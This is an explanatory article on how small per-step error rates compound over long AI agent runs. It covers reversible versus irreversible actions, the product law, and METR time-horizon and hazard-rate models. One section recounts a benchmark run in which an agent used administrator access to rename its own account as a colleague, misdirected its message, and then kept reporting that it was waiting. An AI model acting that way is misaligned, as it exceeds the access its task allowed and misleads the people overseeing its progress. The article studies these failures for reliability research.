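# How small error rates add up over long AI agent runs, and what changes when actions cannot be undone

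## Agent runs, steps, errors and actions that cannot be undone

An AI agent works through a task in a series of decisions, and a small chance of error at each one can add up to a large chance that the whole task goes wrong. How quickly it adds up depends on how the errors affect one another and whether anyone corrects them in time. Some errors have effects that nobody can undo, such as paying the wrong person or emailing a private document to a stranger. Research on these problems draws on reliability engineering, which has long dealt with machines made of imperfect parts, and on recent measurements of agents that run on large language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots.

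### Agents, steps and trajectories

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The language model itself only produces text. Software called the harness, or scaffold, builds the model's input (its context), runs the tools that the model's output calls for, feeds the results back, tracks the task's progress and retries failed calls.

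Researchers disagree on whether the harness is part of the agent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, uses "agent" to mean only the model and its prompting. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean the model and harness together. The broader definition suits questions of reliability better because either the model or the harness can ruin a run. Wang, Wen and colleagues found runs in which a crash had stopped the model and the harness then printed a final answer that no model had produced.

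A step is one decision of the agent together with the action it triggers, such as a tool call or a message. A run, or trajectory, is the full sequence of a task from start to end: a starting state, an action, the observation that comes back, a new state, and so on. "State" covers both the agent's context and the relevant part of the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) points out that after a mistake, an operator can always cut the context back to an earlier point, since it is only data. Doing so does not necessarily reverse what has changed in the outside world.

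Published studies define a step differently, so the same run can have a different step count under each definition. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) counts every call to the language model as a step, while Anthropic's study counts tool calls.

### The "Alex Turner" run

TheAgentCompany is a benchmark that simulates a small software company with its own internal websites and with colleagues played by language models. Wang and colleagues describe one released trajectory from it in detail. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, over the company chat, where a certain code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server.

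The agent had logged into the chat as an administrator. Instead of searching the staff directory for Alex, it opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under its false name. (Xu and colleagues mention what looks like the same episode in passing, but have the agent renaming "another user". Wang and colleagues give the fuller account.)

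Reliability engineering usefully distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system delivers something other than correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or presumed cause of an error.

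In the Alex Turner run, the fault was the decision to rename an account. This caused an error in the chat system, where an account now had a false name. The message to the wrong colleague caused a second error, in the agent's context, which now recorded the question as delivered. The failure was the missing repository and server. The altered user record was arguably also a failure, since the task gave no permission to edit user accounts.

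Many errors never lead to a failure, as Avižienis and colleagues stress. An agent that mistypes a file name, gets an error message and corrects the name has made an error and lost one step. Harm can also occur in a run that completes its task. Wang and colleagues treat an unauthorized disclosure as a safety failure whatever the final answer is. "Failure" therefore covers both a task not done and harm done during the run, and either can occur without the other.

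The per-step error rate is the probability that a given step introduces an error in the sense above. It differs from a failure rate, which also depends on what happens after an error.

### How long is a run?

The log of the Alex Turner run covers 22 minutes and has 201 events, of which 98 are actions by the agent. The agent changed only two things outside itself, the account name and a colleague's inbox. The run is long when measured by actions but very short when measured by external changes, and Wang and colleagues hold that the two changes are what matter.

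Other measures differ just as much. Runs on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), although each decision is simple. RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, instead sets a time limit of up to eight hours.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they take a human. An agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, often 50%. This describes how demanding the work is, and the agent may finish it much faster or slower than a person would. In February 2026, Anthropic presented METR's estimate of nearly five hours for the model Claude Opus 4.5 alongside data from actual use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Only about one in a thousand stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted longer than roughly 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against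 comparing the two figures directly, because METR's tests involve no human interaction, whereas in practice users interrupt and the agent stops to ask questions.

"Horizon length" sounds similar, but it is the number of steps an agent can complete without error at a stated success rate.

The length of a log can also mislead, because an agent may take more or fewer steps than the task requires. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into eighty. On TheAgentCompany, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30% of the tasks and took 27 steps on average. Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 11% and took 40, and Xu and colleagues found that it sometimes looped or explored aimlessly. GPT-4o completed 9% in fewer than 15 steps, apparently because it gave up early. Newer models have long overtaken all three, but plots of success against observed length are still hard to interpret,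 because a long log can mean either that the task was hard or that the agent wasted steps.

### Four classes of action

How long an error lasts depends first on whether the step changed anything outside the agent. An action that does is called state-changing, or "mutating" in some papers; other actions only read information. Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes, borrowing from database research from the 1980s and 1990s on long transactions.

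| Class | What going back takes | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Nothing, since nothing changed | Querying a database |
| Reversible | An action that restores the earlier state exactly | Editing a file under version control, which keeps every earlier version |
| Compensable | A later action that offsets the effect without erasing it | Charging a customer the wrong amount, then refunding it |
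| Irreversible | No means available at acceptable cost | Disclosing a secret to an outsider |

Compensation is easy to overrate because it may not undo all of an action's effects. A refund returns the money, but the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime, and the account history still shows both the charge and the refund. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which deals with agents that operate software through its on-screen interface, gives the example of a cancellation message sent to people who have already read a mistaken notification.

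Whether an action is compensable or irreversible depends partly on how much it takes to make up for it, and people draw the line in different places. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Anthropic uses an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action.

Four classes are enough for most purposes, but some papers use finer scales. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five levels, adding one for effects that only a human, an outside process or open-ended effort can put right. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses twelve. On its scale, a draft of a regulatory filing is fully reversible, but once submitted, the filing is irreversible and has legal effect.

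### Why the class depends on the environment

Deleting a file can be undone only if a backup survives. The command is the same either way, so a list of "dangerous" commands is not enough to identify which actions can't be undone. A list of safe commands is not enough either. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a database query beginning with SELECT, the usual word for reading, can call functions that do more than read.

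They set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must already have authority to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. A backup meets only the first condition, so it cannot undo the disclosure of a secret.

Their experiments show that small details can decide whether an action can be undone. In one, they entered text into a web form, closed the tab and reopened it through the browser's history. Text in a plain box came back intact in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but the box came back empty in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor, and all three kept text in a plain box when the page saved every change locally. The test set-ups differed somewhat between browsers, so the results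 don't rank them, but they do show that "close tab" has no fixed class.

Undoing an action can also cause damage. In another experiment, the agent edited a file and a second writer later changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work in all four test files. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the later work. When both edits fell on the same line, the merge procedure made no change and left the conflict unresolved. An action can therefore become harder to reverse as other people keep working.

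All this makes reversibility labels uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools that agents can use, and Sufi then reviewed a sample with suggestions from an AI model. Of the 148 tools he rated, 75 kept their draft class and 67 moved to a higher one, meaning their actions are harder to undo. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might be watching and who could make the repair. Any figure for the share of irreversible actions is therefore uncertain too.

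By these standards, neither change in the Alex Turner run was irreversible. The agent had administrator rights and could have restored the old account name. A correction would have cleared up most of the confusion from the misdirected message. Both effects remained at the end of the run because the agent never went back to them. Even when an error can be undone, someone has to notice that it needs fixing.

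### A standard case

A customer-service agent might complete a run of 100 steps, with a 1% chance of error at each step. It spends 95 steps looking up orders, drafting replies and updating internal notes. The other five steps are irreversible, because they release payments or send personal data out of the company.

The length is realistic, almost that of the Alex Turner run. The 1% is a round number chosen for easy arithmetic. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls by agents running on its models and found that about 0.8% appeared irreversible, so the standard case, with five irreversible steps, has about six times the average share. That average is only a rough guide, because nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where version control makes many edits easy to undo, and because Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified each call without the rest of the run as context. An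 agent that mainly handles payments or customer letters could well take more than five irreversible steps in a hundred.

To assess such a run, we need to know how often it fails and how bad the failures are. Avižienis and colleagues include both in their definition of dependability, the ability to avoid failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". An average success rate measures only frequency. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that accuracy scores don't distinguish a harmless formatting mistake from the deletion of files. They separately measure how often an agent breaks a rule it was supposed to keep and how much harm follows. They also leave the safety result out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good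 average.

In the standard case, all 100 steps affect how often the run fails. The five irreversible steps have the most effect on how bad a failure is, because someone can still correct or compensate for a mistake at any of the other 95 if they find it before others act on it.

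## The independent-error model and its assumptions

The simplest model of a long run assumes that each step has the same probability p of being right, that errors at different steps are independent, and that the run succeeds only if every step is right. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability p^n.

In the standard case, p is 0.99 and n is 100. The chance of a run with no errors is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Another 37% of runs contain exactly one error, and the remaining 26% contain two or more.

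| Chance that a step is right (p) | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which success drops below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 693 steps |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 6,932 steps |

The percentages along each diagonal are similar because the result depends almost entirely on the expected number of errors, which is the error rate times the number of steps. When that number is one, about 37% of runs finish without an error, whether they have 100 steps at a 1% error rate or 1,000 steps at 0.1%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes a short proof that p^n is never more than e^(−εn), where ε is the per-step error rate, 1 − p, and e is about 2.718. For small error rates the two are nearly equal.

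The same formula gives the horizon length at a chosen success rate s. Setting p^n equal to s and taking logarithms gives:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The agent in the standard case has a horizon of about 69 steps at a 50% success rate, 10 steps at 90% and one step at 99%. To complete all 100 steps 99% of the time, it would need an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step.

### From machine parts to language models

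Reliability engineers know the formula as Lusser's product law, after the engineer Robert Lusser. It applies to components in series, where the system works only if every component works. If the components fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of theirs. Two components with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.8 make a system with a reliability of 0.76, which is lower than either alone. Lusser's colleague Erich Pieruschka pointed out that for n identical components, each with reliability p, the product is p^n.

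The model treats an agent's steps as components in series. The analogy is imperfect because an engineer can test a component by itself, but an agent's later steps use the results of earlier ones as input.

At a debate at New York University in March 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the formula to argue against autoregressive language models, which write one token at a time, each based on the text so far. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) defined e as the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n. He concluded that such models "are doomed" and could not be fixed without a major redesign. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he was still making the claim in September 2025.

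LeCun acknowledges that the argument requires errors to be independent. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called this "a very strong assumption", but he still maintained that the drift away from correct answers is exponential.

The best-known reply is that models can correct themselves. In the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one commenter pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong intermediate answer and then correct it. The chance of a wrong final answer rises with the mistake and falls with the correction, so it doesn't always increase with length. Another participant defended a different version of the worry, arguing that a model that imitates human text imperfectly will, over a long stretch, write sequences that are exponentially unlikely in human text, and so has to handle increasingly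 unfamiliar input. A third objected that an unlikely sequence can still make sense.

Much of this dispute depends on what e counts. If a text that contains a mistake and its correction is still a correct answer, the text never left LeCun's set of correct answers, and e covers only uncorrected mistakes. In that case, e could be far below the rate of ordinary mistakes. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that if e is 1%, the chance of a correct text halves about every 70 tokens, less than a paragraph. Models regularly write pages of sound text, so their rate of uncorrected mistakes per token must be much lower than 1%.

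For the same reason, an error rate per token can't be used as an error rate per step. If each step in the standard case took 200 tokens, a 1% error rate per step would correspond to about 0.005% per token.

The formula also covers only errors that a model makes while writing. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes these from failures of learning. A model that never learned to plan a task properly can fail often and early in its answer, even when the answer is short.

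### The optimistic reading

LeCun's argument holds the error rate fixed and lets the answer grow. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, let the error rate fall and ask how long a task the model can then finish. Their Proposition 1 is the horizon formula above. When p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so the horizon at a 50% success rate is roughly:

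H ≈ 0.693 / (1 − p)

Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% extends the horizon from 69 steps to 138, but raising it from 90% to 90.5% adds less than half a step.

Sinha and colleagues use this to explain how progress can look slow on single steps but fast on long tasks. If the horizon, the length of task that a model can finish, starts at one step and doubles at regular intervals, accuracy per step must rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Gains on a single-step test would shrink from 21 points to 13, 8 and 4, as if progress were stalling, even though the horizon was growing exponentially. They connect this with METR's finding that the time horizon of leading models was doubling about every seven months.

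The algebra is right, but it doesn't show that the trend can continue. Each doubling of the horizon takes a smaller gain in percentage points, but it still requires cutting errors roughly in half, and the proposition doesn't address how hard that is. METR's measure is also based on human working time, so the comparison assumes that the number of steps grows in proportion to that time. Small increases in the error rate also have large effects. An update that raised it from 0.5% to 1% would cut the horizon in half, but would barely register on a test of single steps.

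In the same 2024 interview, LeCun answered that fine-tuning can improve a model on the questions people commonly ask, but that the range of possible prompts is far too large to cover. If so, an error rate measured on familiar tasks will be lower than the rate on unfamiliar ones.

### Four premises

The formula has four assumptions: errors are independent, the error rate is constant, every error is fatal, and the number of steps is fixed. Sinha and colleagues state the first three explicitly and adopt them only for their derivation. Any of the four can be wrong, and violating them does not always shift the prediction in the same direction.

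Of the model's assumptions, independence has the largest effect in theory. Without it, a 1% error rate at each of 100 steps could leave anywhere from 0% to 99% of runs clean. The share would be 99% if one run in a hundred went wrong at every step and the rest had no errors, and 0% if every run had exactly one error, at a random step.

In practice, errors often cluster. *World Model Science* (2026) compared agents' errors on a retail task with random draws at the same average rate, and found that the agents' errors were more clustered and included more large bursts. With clustering, more runs finish without errors than p^n predicts, but the runs that go wrong contain more errors.

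The error rate can also change during a run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured an average accuracy per step of 58% in the first third of long runs and 44% in the last third. A rising error rate makes predictions from short tests too optimistic. Suppose the agent in the standard case had an error rate of 0.5% per step for the first 50 steps and 1.5% for the rest. Someone who had seen only the first half would expect 61% of runs to finish without an error, but only 37% would. Some tasks come close to a constant rate. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that the error rate per step on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, stayed stable as the number of disks grew.

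Not every error is fatal, and repairing some of them raises success above p^n. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) describes an experiment on texts that a model had begun and was about to get wrong. The model completed 33% of them correctly when it carried on, and 79% when the experimenters deleted the last eight tokens and let it try again. If the agent in the standard case repaired half its errors in time, 61% of its runs would succeed instead of 37%. However, the experimenters already knew where the model was going wrong, and an agent would have to detect that itself.

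The number of steps depends on the agent's route. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on long jobs that required a series of calls to web services. On jobs with nominally 20 subtasks, successful runs took a median of 14 tool calls, while one failed run took 168. Shortcuts raise the success rate above the prediction, and detours lower it. At a 1% error rate, the chance of a clean run is 55% over 60 steps and 24% over 140. Errors cause many of the detours, so less accurate agents often have longer runs.

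### Do all steps matter equally?

A constant error rate and fatal errors together imply that every step matters equally. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject this for tokens. They argue that a few "key" tokens, such as factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic, decide whether a text is right. Grammar and the surrounding text largely determine the others. If k of the n tokens are key, their model is:

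P(correct) ≈ (1 − a)^k × (1 − b)^(n − k)

Here a is the error rate at key tokens and b is the much lower rate at all others. According to the paper, b should approach zero as the context grows, so success would depend almost entirely on k, the number of key tokens.

Their evidence that key tokens are rare comes from earlier studies. Fang and colleagues found that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. A model's prediction error on those tokens correlates almost perfectly with its performance on long-text tasks (−0.96), while its error on the other 91% shows practically no correlation. In another study, changing a well-chosen 5–10% of the tokens in a text was enough to flip a model's decision, while random changes to a much larger share had no effect.

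How k grows with n matters most for long runs. Arbuzov and colleagues consider three possibilities: k grows with the logarithm of n, grows with a fractional power of n such as the square root, or stops growing. The table applies these to steps and adds the case where k stays a constant share of n. It assumes 10 key steps in the first 100, a 1% error rate at each key step and no errors elsewhere.

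| How the number of key steps grows | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| With the square root of length | 90% | 72% | 37% |
| With the logarithm of length | 90% | 86% | 82% |
| Not at all beyond 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the first row, success still decays exponentially, but ten times more slowly. The measurements support this row best because the 9% figure is a share of all tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues describe k/n as "small and stable" when presenting their evidence, which fits poorly with their hypothesis that k grows more slowly than n. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates on the same benchmark, and that they inferred their decay curves from supporting evidence rather than fitting them to data.

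For the last row, they cite a method that compresses a model's context by 99% and loses less than 1.5% in accuracy. This shows that a model needs to consult little of the earlier text, not that it has to get few tokens right. Dependence on distant context is also an imperfect sign of a token's importance. A digit in an account number copied from the line above depends only on nearby text, but getting it wrong can send a payment to a stranger.

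Concentrating errors in a few steps doesn't by itself raise the chance of success. If all the errors in the standard case of 100 steps with a 1% error rate fell on ten key steps, each of those steps would have a 10% error rate, and the chance of success would be 0.9^10, or 35%, slightly worse than the original 37%. The chance of success improves only if many of the errors included in the 1% rate are harmless, or if longer runs add few key steps.

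Token-level figures are also hard to apply to agent steps. If 9% of tokens are key, a 50-token tool call would contain four or five key tokens on average, so almost every step could be a key step. Arbuzov and colleagues leave the link between tokens and steps to future work.

Agents may still have key steps for other reasons, as the two external changes in the Alex Turner run suggest. In the standard case, the five irreversible steps are obvious candidates. Choosing key steps only by type of action would miss others, such as a lookup at step 40 that, if wrong, could send the payment at step 41 to the wrong person.

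### Why the formula is still useful

Wang and colleagues call p^n "only a baseline", but it is a useful one because it needs only one measured number and gives a definite prediction to compare with results. A success rate above the prediction suggests clustered errors, repairs or skipped steps, while a rate below it suggests a rising error rate, detours or harder steps in longer tasks.

Wan and colleagues used the formula this way. For each model, they multiplied its success rates on individual subtasks and compared the product with its success on whole chains of subtasks. For chains of two, the prediction and the result agreed at 84%. For chains of 20, the prediction was 41%, but the models passed 74%. (These figures leave out two groups of jobs containing many chains that no model ever passed.)

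They give two likely reasons for the gap. A model that handles the early subtasks in a chain tends to handle the later ones too, so failures cluster. The grading is also lenient, checking only the final subtask and the earlier ones that later work depends on. This makes the result weaker evidence against independence than it looks, because a run that can skip some of the 20 subtasks isn't a fair test of a formula that multiplies the success rates of all 20.

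*Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of 23,392 runs by ten models, reports a case where the formula overestimates success. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 0.758^4, or 33%, but the model succeeded on only 22%. The paper attributes the shortfall to correlated errors, because agents tend to persist in a mistake. However, if errors cluster while the average error rate stays the same, more runs should be error-free, so a rising error rate or harder steps would explain the result better. Averaged across all ten models, success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, which is above the formula's prediction of 0.763^4, or 34%. This comparison is rough, because applying the formula to each model separately and then averaging would give a somewhat higher prediction.

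Other models may fit better where the baseline fails. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks drops sharply, typically at a length between 10 and 300, and attributes the drop to errors that influence one another across the whole output. Raju and Netrapalli's *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (2026) uses two parameters, one for the noise in each elementary operation and one for the number of plausible wrong tokens. Its curve fits many repetitive tasks very well, though not all. Miranda proposes testing p^n against a model in which a system can go off course and recover. These alternatives mostly describe narrow tasks or remain proposals, and Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether the reliability of long runs follows any general predictive theory.

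## Whether the failure rate stays constant as tasks get longer

Under the product law, the hundredth step of a run is as likely to fail as the first. The main public evidence on this comes from METR, which measures how AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. The results don't fit a constant failure rate very well, but the reason is much less clear.

### How METR measures time horizons

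METR's suite has about 230 tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person from a second to more than 20 hours. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of them against the clock and averages the times of the successful attempts, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If no one has finished a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

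To calculate the 50% time horizon, which METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced, METR fits a log-logistic curve to the model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / T50)^β)

Here t is the human working time for a task, T50 is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. For example, the 80% horizon is T50 × (1/4)^(1/β).

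METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at the usual 50% success rate, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

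An agent's 80% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is much shorter than its 50% horizon. In a March 2026 note, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and the note's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons for newer models, extrapolated from METR's data, with the companies' own figures for real work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the companies' figures as about 16 and 9 minutes, which makes the extrapolated horizons roughly nine and six hours. Naam discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth were, there would be no 80% horizon.

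All these estimates have wide margins of error. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. When METR (2026) released the version of the suite behind that estimate, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Human times in the November suite are mostly estimates too.

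The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long tasks take people and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

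METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. The result would also be very sensitive to broken tasks, since one broken task in a set of 100 would account for all of the 1% of failures allowed. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates, but this does not establish how long the 99% horizon is now.

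### The constant-hazard model

Survival analysis, the statistical study of how long things last before failing, offers a way to estimate the failure rate as tasks get longer. The survival curve, S(t), gives the probability of lasting beyond time t without failing. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of time, given no failure so far. For AI agents, "time" here means the time a human would need for the task.

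Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate. Success then falls exponentially:

S(t) = 0.5^(t / T50)

This model applies the product law to minutes of human work instead of steps. The 50% horizon becomes a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Subtasks can differ in length. An hour's work carries the same risk of failure whether it consists of six 10-minute pieces or one 20-minute piece and forty 1-minute pieces.

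The half-life also determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. In METR's original trend, horizons doubled every seven months. Ord calculated that, at that pace, agents' 99% horizon would reach a given length about four years after their 50% horizon did. At the newer pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the delay would be a little under two years.

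Ord first calculated that, with a constant failure rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, within the margin of error. Exponential curves also fitted the results of six agents about as well as METR's curves, despite having one adjustable parameter instead of two. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. But he compared the curves by eye, and called for a formal statistical test.

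The match is worse for Opus 4.6. If its failure rate were constant, its half-life of almost 12 hours would imply an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, more than three times METR's estimate.

### The Weibull refit

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton ran a formal test on METR's data. He used the Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis that allows the hazard rate to change:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

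The scale λ is the task length at which success has fallen to about 37%. The hazard rate is proportional to t^(κ − 1), where t is the task length and κ is the shape. If κ is 1, the rate is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. If κ is above 1, the rate rises with length, as it does for a machine part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the rate falls.

Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for humans. At a κ of 0.6, the hazard rate drops by about 24% each time the task length doubles. Newer models had much larger values of λ, so they failed less at every length, but κ, which sets the shape of the decline, showed no clear trend.

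After seeing these results, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026) that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He changed his mind because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since the Weibull curve includes the exponential as a special case and so can always fit at least as well.

One result still puzzled Ord. Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, which should have meant an unusually low, human-like κ, but its estimated κ was similar to that of other models. He suspected noise in the data.

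The refit is strong evidence against a constant hazard rate across METR's suite, but it doesn't show that the Weibull is the right replacement. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better overall, and in Hamilton's comparison each curve fit better for seven of the 14 models. METR's March note tested how well several curves predicted results on groups of similar tasks left out of the fit. The Weibull and log-logistic did similarly well, and the best predictions came from a log-logistic curve with the same slope for every model. Differences in slope between models may therefore be mostly noise.

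### What this means for the 99% horizon

For a Weibull curve, the horizon at success rate q is:

T_q = T50 × (ln q / ln 0.5)^(1/κ)

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours. For 99% success, the term in brackets is 0.0145. With a κ of 1, the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times ten hours, or just under nine minutes. With a κ of 0.6, the exponent is 1.67 and the 99% horizon is about half a minute.

| Success rate | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | Weibull (κ = 0.6) | Log-logistic (β = 1) |
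|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 h 13 min | 1 h 31 min | 2 h 30 min |
| 90% | 1 h 31 min | 26 min | 1 h 7 min |
| 99% | 8.7 min | 31 seconds | 6.1 min |

A falling hazard rate raises the chance of success on tasks longer than the 50% horizon. For a 40-hour task, this agent's chance of success is 6% under the constant-hazard model and 20% under the Weibull model with a κ of 0.6.

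The same trade-off appears in the standard case of 100 steps with a 1% error rate, where the 50% horizon is 69 steps. If κ were 0.6 and the horizon stayed the same, success would rise only from 37% to 42% over 100 steps, and from 0.004% to about 3% over 1,000 steps. But single-step tasks would fail about 5% of the time instead of 1%.

The Weibull and log-logistic curves fit the data about equally well but give very different 99% horizons. In the table, the Weibull's is about a twelfth of the log-logistic's. Ord reports a twentieth, and the exact ratio depends on the slopes. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he stresses that the data aren't enough to choose between them and that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

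The Weibull model also gives implausible results at this extreme. With the human κ of 0.37, a person with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have a 99% horizon of 0.4 seconds.

METR's note shows why such figures are so unstable. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the log-logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower along its whole length. METR tested the effect by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The curve became steeper, which cut the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 but almost doubled its 80% horizon, to more than two hours. Extending the curves to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds with the original data and about four minutes with the altered data, so a small number of failures on short tasks changes the estimate by a factor of more than ten.

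Those failures may be what a user needs to know about. METR also tried a curve with a reliability ceiling, which caps success at 99.5% even on trivial tasks. If an agent's true ceiling were below 99%, it would have no 99% horizon, because it would fail more than 1% of the time on even the shortest tasks. Neither the Weibull nor the ordinary log-logistic curve would show this.

Other choices in the analysis have smaller effects. Under the alternatives METR considered reasonable, the 50% horizon of recent models fell by up to 35% and the 80% horizon rose by up to 100%. METR thinks the selection of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of these choices, often a factor of two in either direction.

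### Mixing easy and hard tasks

METR's data record whether an agent passed a ten-minute task and whether it passed a different, ten-hour task, but not when during the ten hours it went wrong. They therefore don't track what happens "as a task goes on", the phrase used in the title of Ord's second essay. The falling hazard rate is inferred by comparing tasks of different lengths, and it can appear even if no agent ever becomes less likely to fail during a run.

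Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. For each minute of task length, the agent has a constant 1% chance of failing on easy tasks and a constant 10% chance on hard ones.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success | Apparent hazard in the next minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.5% |
| 10 minutes | 90% | 35% | 63% | 3.5% |
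| 30 minutes | 74% | 4% | 39% | 1.5% |
| 60 minutes | 55% | 0.2% | 27% | 1.0% |

The apparent hazard rate falls by more than 80% because the agent soon fails most of the hard tasks, so nearly all the remaining successes are on easy ones. A Weibull curve through the overall success rates at 10 and 60 minutes has a κ of about 0.57, close to the values for real models. The example uses invented numbers, but it shows that ordinary differences in difficulty could produce a κ this low.

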